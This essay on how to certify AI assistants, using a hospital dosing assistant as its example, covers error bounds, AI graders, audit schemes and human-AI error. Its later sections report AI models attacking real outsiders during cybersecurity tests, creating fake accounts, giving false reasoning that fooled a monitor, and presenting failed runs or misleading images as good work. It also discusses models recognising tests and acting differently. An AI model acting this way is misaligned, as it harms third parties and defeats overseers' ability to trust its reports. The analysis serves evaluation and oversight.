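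A limit of one serious error in 1,000 answers would allow 73 serious errors a year at a hospital that asks 200 questions a day. The hospital could defend that number if its staff do worse without the assistant. For example, if people looking up doses by hand make a serious error once in 400 answers, the hospital already has about 180 a year. To measure the staff's error rate, the certifier could give some of the test questions to nurses and doctors working as they normally do. If a pharmacist still checked each of the assistant's answers and caught nine errors in ten, about seven a year would reach patients, but then the hospital would no longer be relying on the assistant.

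The limit also looks different once many hospitals buy the product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers can miss failures because a product answers far more questions in use than in testing. At 100 hospitals, an error that happens once in 100,000 answers would occur 73 times a year, though it would probably not appear in 3,000 test cases. The paper's method scores the risk of each test question and projects how the risk will grow with the number of questions.

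Testers can sometimes use fewer cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines testing with mathematical proof, so testers only need to sample the inputs that the proof doesn't cover. If a proved calculator handled 90% of dosing questions, the rest could have a serious error rate of 1 in 100 without breaking the overall limit, and testers would need about 300 clean cases to show that. But the saving disappears if a language model first has to pass the right numbers to the calculator, as it apparently does in UpDoc.

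*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses another old technique, starting tests from an intermediate point. Suppose the assistant misreads a patient's weight once in 100 cases and then overlooks the resulting absurd dose one time in ten. Testers can measure the second rate by planting hundreds of wrong weights instead of waiting for misreadings, then multiply the two rates to get an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. That figure covers only errors that start with a misread weight.

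### Ten groups of patients

The certifier might divide patients into ten groups, such as people over 80 and people with kidney disease. If 3,000 cases are split evenly, each group has 300, and a group with no serious errors in the test could still have a true rate of 1%. Showing that every group meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no serious errors. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 in every group would have only a 5% chance of passing, so a fair test would have to allow some errors and include even more cases.

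The certifier must also decide what happens when one group fails. If one failed group blocks the whole certificate, an assistant that is unsafe for even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the certificate instead lists whichever groups passed, an assistant exactly at the limit in all ten groups has a 40% chance of passing in at least one by luck. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 5,300 clean cases per group.

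A compromise that needs fewer cases is to keep the strict limit for patients as a whole and set a looser one, say 1 in 300, for each group. That takes about 900 clean cases per group, or 9,000 in all. The assistant could then be three times as dangerous for one group as the overall limit suggests, so the certificate should show both limits.

An assistant's reliability can depend as much on the language as on the illness. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies AI systems that act only when their confidence is above a certain level. With 500 labelled examples, testers could certify such a level for one system in every split of the data in English, but in only 12% of splits in Khmer. A hospital with many foreign patients or staff would need results for the languages they use.

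### Several questions about one patient

A certifier can easily collect 3,000 questions from hospital records by taking five about each of 600 patients. But all five answers about a patient may be right or wrong together, depending on whether the assistant reads the patient's weight correctly, so the certifier can safely count only 600 independent trials. If there are no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is then 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the five answers were less closely linked, the evidence would be somewhat stronger, but the certifier would have to estimate how closely they were linked. It is simpler to draw one question from each of 3,000 patients, preferably at several hospitals.

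Asking the same 600 questions five times has a similar drawback. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST guide, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Testers often confuse the two. Repeating the 600 questions gives a precise figure for benchmark accuracy, but a hospital needs generalized accuracy, because its nurses will ask other questions.

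The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in the testers' choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, notes that two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider population of questions. The guide recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. In tests of 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

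### When the grader is another AI

If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes on every answer, grading 3,000 answers would take them 1,000 hours in total. A language model could grade them overnight, but it would sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct an overall score for these mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would then score

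0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%.

The certifier calculates the true accuracy as (87% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 95%. The grader's two rates come from a sample of answers that people have also graded. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 such answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs far more precision than that. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true errors into a limit on the share of answers that the grader flags:

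limit on flags = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × limit on errors

Suppose the grader detects 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. It would flag 1% of a perfect assistant's answers, and 1% + 89% × 0.1% = 1.089% of the answers from an assistant at the 0.1% limit on serious errors. In 3,000 answers, the certifier would have to tell about 33 flags from 30, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

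Grading more answers by machine doesn't solve this, because the certifier also has to know the machine's false alarm rate very precisely. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to grade about 34,000 correct answers to give even a perfect assistant a 50% chance of passing. They could decide whether the assistant passes without the machine by grading 3,000 answers themselves. An imperfect grader is much more useful at the 25% error limit the paper uses to illustrate its method, because errors are common there.

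For rare errors, it is better to let the AI grader choose which answers people check. Pharmacists would review the 30 or so flagged answers and count only the errors they confirmed, so false alarms would not affect the count. If the grader detects 90% of serious errors, about 3,300 cases give the same assurance as 3,000 graded by people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which a grader with low confidence searches the web and passes the answer to a person if its confidence is still low.

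The 90% detection rate is the weak point. Serious errors are too rare to measure it on real answers, so the certifier would have to plant some, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The grader may also share the assistant's blind spots.

### Monthly updates

If the company updates its product every month and the certifier starts over each time, the test needs 36,000 clean cases a year. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and if all twelve versions were that bad, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

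The certifier can save work by running the old questions through the new version and having pharmacists grade only the answers whose substance has changed. If 150 of 3,000 answers have changed, grading takes 50 hours instead of 1,000. The old questions remain a fair test as long as they stay secret and the company learns only whether it passed. If it learns which questions it got wrong, it can fix those answers and leave similar errors in place. An AI grader may also need to be rechecked on the new version's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers not to assume that a grader's error rates for one model hold for another.

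Monitoring is too slow to replace these tests. Suppose pharmacists review 100 randomly chosen answers a week, and the hospital suspends the assistant if they find three serious errors in 1,000. If an update raised the error rate to 1 in 200, this rule would lead to a suspension within ten weeks about 88% of the time. In ten weeks, the assistant would give about 70 dangerous answers. The certificate should therefore also list a single death or a group of similar errors as grounds for suspending the assistant.

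Checking the results every week also creates a statistical problem, because an ordinary 95% bound is valid only if people check once, at a time fixed in advance. "Anytime-valid" bounds hold however often people check. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to put an upper limit on the chance of kinds of failure nobody has seen before.

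The classical Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will fail in a new way is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of answers reviewed. If six kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 answers, the estimate is 0.2%. The paper's upper bound was tighter than bounds based on Good-Turing, and in an experiment with up to 3,000 observations it held throughout 97.3% of the time. A hospital could use such a bound to decide whether it has tested long enough, although several rare, harmless kinds of failure would count for more in the bound than a single fatal kind.

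### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Two assistants with the same error rate can pose different problems for a hospital. If an assistant gives the wrong dose for the same few drugs every time, the hospital can stop using it for those drugs, but it can't do this with an assistant whose mistakes are unpredictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument and urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of testing.

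Rabanser and colleagues, whose work the comment draws on, tested robustness by rewording instructions, changing data formats and making connected tools fail. They divided the accuracy under each change by the original accuracy, so an assistant whose accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when nurses phrased their questions differently would score 0.95. Agents generally coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

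Predictability depends partly on whether an agent is more confident when it is right. The researchers compare successes with failures, one pair at a time, and measure how often the agent was more confident about the success. If an agent scored high, a hospital could send its least confident answers to a pharmacist. On one of the two sets of tasks, recent models had not noticeably improved on this measure, although their average confidence had become more realistic.

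Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a trial into normal use, and require higher scores from agents that act without human approval. A certificate for the dosing assistant could reasonably include such scores, but they can't replace the limit on serious errors, because an assistant could score perfectly on consistency while recommending the same fatal dose every time.

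Official guidance is still mostly about how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices in January 2026 for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. In August, NIST published another draft to help organisations design evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, doesn't cover how to interpret results and refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties of testing agents. A hospital using this guidance would still have to decide for itself how many dosing errors are too many.

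NIST's AITE programme has also begun to test models on data that their developers cannot see and that outside organisations can supply (Bordoloi, 2026). It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. If NIST extended it to medical questions, hospitals could contribute dosing cases without revealing the answers to developers.

### What existing schemes certify

Several schemes already offer certificates or audits for AI, but they examine different things.

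| Scheme | What assessors examine | Would it give a hospital the dosing error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | No |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets legal requirements | Perhaps, in the maker's accuracy figures |
| AICPA and AIUC certification | A company's controls, with technical tests of its AI agents | Only if the tests cover dosing |
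| White House accord | Whether a developer's safety controls work | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for management systems. A certified company has shown an assessor that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and keeps records. Some assessors are accounting firms, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that one won accreditation in July. Although careful management may well lead to better products, a company could meet the standard and still sell an assistant that gets one dose in 50 wrong. The aviation software standard DO-178C has a similar weakness.

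The European Union's AI Act comes closer to certifying a product. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Depending on the product, the maker either assesses the system itself or uses an outside body. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the maker planned for the change in the original assessment, much as under the FDA's change control plans. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate, so two makers could justify very different limits for the same task.

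In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests that are repeated every quarter. If an assistant were updated monthly, two of every three new versions would reach hospitals untested.

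The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor assesses whether the controls on their most advanced models work, including controls against cyberattacks and biological threats (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An independent committee of each company's board receives the findings. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A hospital could learn little from even a thorough audit of this kind about whether an assistant gives the right drug doses, because the dosing company adds its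 own instructions and database to the model.

### Who pays the certifier, and who is liable?

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, since it profits from the certificate. But a certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient rival. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Her company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but she gives an example of a real conflict, in which a firm helps design a company's controls and then judges them.

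Hospitals could pay instead, though it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat a full test with 1,000 hours of grading. They could share the cost, or developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could choose the certifier and pay it from that fund. Developers would then still bear the cost, but they could not pick a lenient certifier or threaten to replace a strict one.

A government certifier might not be independent either. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out. The certifier also needs the power to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release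 but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The certificate allows some errors, but someone should still be liable for them. A patient who receives a tenfold overdose should be compensated even if she is one of the 73 a year that the hospital accepted. It makes sense for the developer to pay when the assistant errs within its certified use, as the maker of IDx-DR has agreed to do. The hospital should be liable if it uses the assistant outside that scope, for example on newborns, or ignores a suspension. If the developer changed the model without telling anyone, it should not be able to use the certificate in its defence.

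If the certifier had to pay for every error, nobody would offer certificates at an affordable price. The certifier could instead be liable for careless work, such as testing the wrong version or counting five questions about one patient as five independent cases. Hospitals and patients would need the right to sue, since a developer that paid for a lenient test would have no reason to. Courts could judge the certifier's work only if it kept the questions, the answers and the exact version it tested.

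## Where the comparison between AI assistants and instruments fails

Most items on the dosing assistant's certificate come from practices developed for breath analysers, flight software and medical devices. All of these practices rely on inferring how a tool will behave in use from how it behaved in a test. That inference is fairly safe for a water meter, which measures one quantity, gives nearly the same reading each time, changes slowly and responds to water the same way whether or not an inspector is testing it. AI assistants can differ on all of these points, though some differences matter much more than others.

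### Requests that nobody anticipated

Users can ask an AI assistant for anything they can put into words, so testers have no complete list of requests from which to draw a representative sample. The mix of requests also changes as people get used to the product. Suppose an assistant makes serious errors on 0.1% of routine questions and 5% of unusual ones. If 1% of questions are unusual, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. If users grow bolder and 10% of their questions are unusual, the same assistant's error rate rises to about 0.6%, roughly four times as high.

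A certifier can avoid much of this problem by approving one narrow task. The research group Epoch AI tests AI models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, without having needed to know how well the model does anything else.

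A narrow approval protects people only if the assistant never receives requests outside it or reliably declines them. IDx-DR accepts only photographs of the retina, but users can type anything into an assistant's text box. If a dosing assistant's approval excluded newborns, the certifier would also have to test whether it declines questions about them.

An AI model's skill at one task is a less dependable guide to its skill at others than a doctor's or lawyer's is. This weakens the argument that can be made for broader approval, that doctors and lawyers are general too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares two models on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that chose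 by the overall score would get the model that was weaker at software engineering.

### The same question, different answers

In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the setting that normally adds randomness turned off. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same hundred or so words and word fragments. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were the same.

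Engineers can therefore remove this kind of variation if they accept slower processing. Variation due to wording is harder to remove. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language. The four models they tested became about 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a request affects how readily a model flatters or agrees with the user. It also found that an AI agent's measured capability rises when testers let it use more computing power, so a certificate should state how much they allowed.

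A test is still valid if its questions are worded as users word them. If the tester draws 3,000 real messages at random, with their typing errors, the measured error rate already includes the effect of wording. The risk comes from tests that use tidy questions written by experts. Showing that an assistant answers one particular question safely is also much harder than measuring its average error rate. If an assistant gives a fatal dose for one in 20 phrasings of a question, a tester would have to try 59 random phrasings to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

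### Updates that make a different tool

Instruments also change, but usually in small steps. The fuel cell in a breath analyser ages over months, so if an instrument is accurate in January and in July, it was probably accurate in April. This reasoning fails for an AI model that its developer replaced in March and again in May, because neither test covered the version in use in April.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Pre-release tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery.

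*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report by AISI researchers, describes a much larger change. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise named the system the model was allowed to attack, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt on an outsider |
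|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These are separately named models, and a silent update would normally change less. But the test results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by a factor of 200, even though the numbering suggests a minor update. The OpenAI results changed in the opposite direction, from none to almost a third.

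GPT-5.5's clean score also shows why a good result may not last. When that model stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. For the later models from both companies, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops because it can't get any further may go on once an update makes it more capable, even if nothing else changes.

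Software is easier to certify than an instrument in one respect, because an unchanged copy doesn't age. A hospital that could keep the tested version would never need to recalibrate it, though its patients and their questions would still change. But suppliers retire old versions, and each new version needs testing. Regulators' plans for updates address both problems but have drawbacks.

### Tests that stand in for work

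Benchmarks consist of questions that are easy to mark, and buyers have to guess how well the scores predict real work. Epoch checked this by giving models its own office tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article. Staff marked the results by the same criteria they would use for a colleague's work.

Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November 2026 round. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on the hand-marked tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

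A model can score a high percentage on a task and still produce a useless result. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues point out that their staff would have rejected or revised every task if a person had handed it in, although the best models met 65% of the criteria.

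Breath analysers also measure a proxy, using breath alcohol to estimate blood alcohol, but New Jersey's court knew in which direction that conversion usually errs. No such conversion exists between benchmark scores and performance at work. Two models with the same benchmark score can differ by 17 points in their performance at work, so a correction that suited one would be wrong for the other.

The 17 points are uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The benchmark ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, the opposite of Epoch's order, but rates it poor at software engineering. Both results may be right, because they concern different work. Many benchmarks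 have more basic faults. Of eight that Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that people had already completed on the freelance website Upwork, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% since the index appeared. On one job, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a building that it had made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. A judge who saw only the picture would have accepted the work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that the index favours projects people can judge by eye, and that tests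 of this kind use self-contained tasks, so high scores would not prove that AI could do a whole job.

The remedy is to test the assistant in the setting where it will be used, which is expensive but familiar. IDx-DR's makers had good laboratory results and still had to run a trial in ordinary clinics. A hospital should give little weight to a dosing assistant's rank on a medical benchmark if nobody has tested it on dosing questions from real wards.

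### The tool and the person using it

The hospital could still misjudge an assistant that scored perfectly on real questions, because patients and staff have to ask the questions and act on the answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to four groups and gave them written medical scenarios. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. Everyone had to name the likely conditions and decide where to seek care.

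| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the fourth group. Users and models both communicated poorly. Users often left out symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several, users did not always pick it. The researchers also had another language model play the patient, a much cheaper test, but its results did not predict how real people would do.

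These models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced all three. A newer assistant that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation could close much of the gap. But a higher score for the model alone would not establish that the gap had narrowed, because the old models already scored 95% on their own.

Flawed AI advice can mislead doctors as well as the public, even though doctors know more. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the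 cases they appeared in, scores on those three cases were about 28 points lower.

That gap may overstate automation bias. Neither group worked without AI, so part of the difference may be help that the second group never got rather than harm from bad advice. The errors were far more frequent than a certified product's would be, and doctors who saw a mistake once a month instead of in every second case might well be less alert. Despite these limits, a hospital can't assume that a trained doctor will catch the assistant's errors.

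Testing the person and the program together solves most of this, and IDx-DR's trial did so by having newly trained clinic staff operate the camera. But people are slow. A program can answer 3,000 questions overnight, while getting through 3,000 cases at six per doctor would take 500 doctors.

### Thousands of users, one set of mistakes

Suppose 5% of doctors don't know that a combination of two drugs is dangerous. If 1,000 doctors each have a patient who might be given it, about 50 patients will be prescribed it, and a pharmacist or second doctor will probably notice in time to protect most of them. Now suppose all the doctors rely on one program, which has a 5% chance of lacking the same fact. The average number of patients prescribed the combination is still 50. Usually nobody is prescribed it, but one time in 20 all 1,000 patients are, with no differently informed colleague to notice.

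Checking one model's answers with a second model helps less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

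To see what this does to a check, take two models that each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and accept an answer only when they agree. If their mistakes were independent and random, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would agree on a wrong answer in about 0.33%. If each is wrong half the time when the other is, both are wrong on 5%, and at Kim's rate they agree on a wrong answer in 3%, nine times as often. The check still removes most errors, but a hospital that assumed independence would badly overrate it. (Separately written flight programs failed together for a similar reason.)

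Instruments can share errors too, which is why New Jersey required an outside thermometer. The same precaution works for AI. Testers can compare some of the answers with a source that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a pharmacist or a laboratory result, and count how often two models fail together. Without such a source, using models to check one another's answers repeatedly will not expose the mistakes they share.

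### Systems that can recognise a test

All the replies so far depend on an assistant responding to the same request in the same way in a test as in use. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on this for some kinds of behaviour.

In July, AISI measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created false accounts to get it approved. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

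In its reasoning, the model described the stranger as part of the simulation. AISI's researchers replayed the case with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was not allowed, but when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said it would do harm. This is a problem for any licence based on an oral examination, since a model can answer correctly about a rule and then break it halfway through a long task.

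In the 100 simulated exercises, the rate fell from 60% to 1% or less in Anthropic's later models. But those models' reasoning was also much more likely to mention that they might be taking a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

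Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have acted more carefully if it had believed it was on the real internet. So the 32% in the table may be too high and the figures near zero may be too low, and nobody knows by how much.

The rule of three shows the effect on a certificate. Suppose an assistant recognises a share *r* of the test cases and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) cases reveal anything about its conduct in use, so after *n* clean cases the upper bound on its failure rate is

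3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)).

If the assistant recognises none of the 3,000 cases, the bound is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound is 1%, as if the test had only 300 cases. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, even with a million more cases of the same kind.

Testers would need to know *r*, but the available measures disagree. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct was being tested, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said so 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had reasons for suspicion that it never wrote down.

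Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, is unlikely. In October the evaluation group METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They judged the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say it removed nothing and did not alter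 their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring this kind of risk. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of conduct, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the models' conduct or only taught them to do well on the tests.

An assistant's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test covers things the assistant can do properly but may not do in ordinary use, such as respecting limits on its authority or admitting that it skipped a step. It matters less for tests of knowledge, because an assistant that doesn't know the dose for a rare drug won't learn it by recognising the test. A hospital can therefore be reasonably confident in a test of dosing knowledge, but should be less confident in a test of whether the assistant would alter a patient's record without permission.

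### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have dealt before with a product that behaved differently during tests. They used to measure a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

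Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that lowered emissions during laboratory tests, so more of those tests would not have revealed the problem. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. California's regulator investigated, and Volkswagen's explanations did not hold up. After regulators refused to approve its next year's diesel models, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

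The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by telling manufacturers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions and would not disclose them in advance. The European Union was already preparing a road test and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. It at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test, because results vary more on the road. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and paid billions of dollars in penalties, which gave other manufacturers a strong reason not to do the same.

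A body that certifies AI assistants could copy the road test by measuring how an assistant behaves in ordinary work. It could run the assistant unseen alongside normal care, or slip invented patients into the real queue, as Houston's crime laboratory does with mock cases. A capable model might spot the invented patients, as some of Houston's examiners spotted mock cases, so the certifier would have to check how often that happened.

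AI assistants differ from Volkswagen's cars in three ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, which gave investigators code to find and people to prosecute, whereas a model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. The cars' software also recognised tests by a few fixed signs, while a model may react to any detail that makes a scenario look artificial. Finally, a sensor in an exhaust pipe measures pollution whatever the software does, but people monitoring an AI assistant often depend on its own account of its actions. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring program would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's false reasoning made the behaviour look legitimate. Records that the model can't edit, such as a hospital's log of every change to a prescription, are more like the exhaust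 sensor.

### Which differences more evidence can settle

A simple way to sort these differences is by whether a larger or better test of the same kind would bring the measured error rate closer to the true one.

| Difference | Would more testing be enough? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Variable answers | Yes | Questions in users' own words, with repeats |
| Updates | Yes | A frozen version, or a new test for each one |
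| Benchmarks in place of work | Yes | Real tasks, marked by people |
| Users' mistakes | Yes | Trials of people and program together |
| Shared errors | Only with an outside source of correct answers | Counts of how often models fail together |
| Unlimited requests | No | A narrower task, with everything else blocked |
| Recognition of tests | No, for conduct | Evidence from use that the model cannot tell from ordinary work |

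The first four differences are matters of degree. They make certification slower and more expensive, and for very rare errors the expense may be prohibitive, as it is for flight software, but each additional case still adds information. An assistant open to every request poses a different problem, because there is no defined set of cases for the error rate to describe. When an assistant recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently, the set of cases is defined, but the results don't describe how it behaves in ordinary use.

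Misbehaviour in a test is still informative even if the model took the test for a simulation, because a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it described a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such failures as important evidence. A clean result from a test the model may have recognised deserves much less weight. Until clean results are more trustworthy, a hospital has to limit what the assistant can do rather than rely on it to behave well. A dosing assistant that can read records but not change them, and whose doses pass through a fixed limit like the 20% cap in UpDoc, will stay within those bounds whether or not it has recognised a test, provided the limits are sound.
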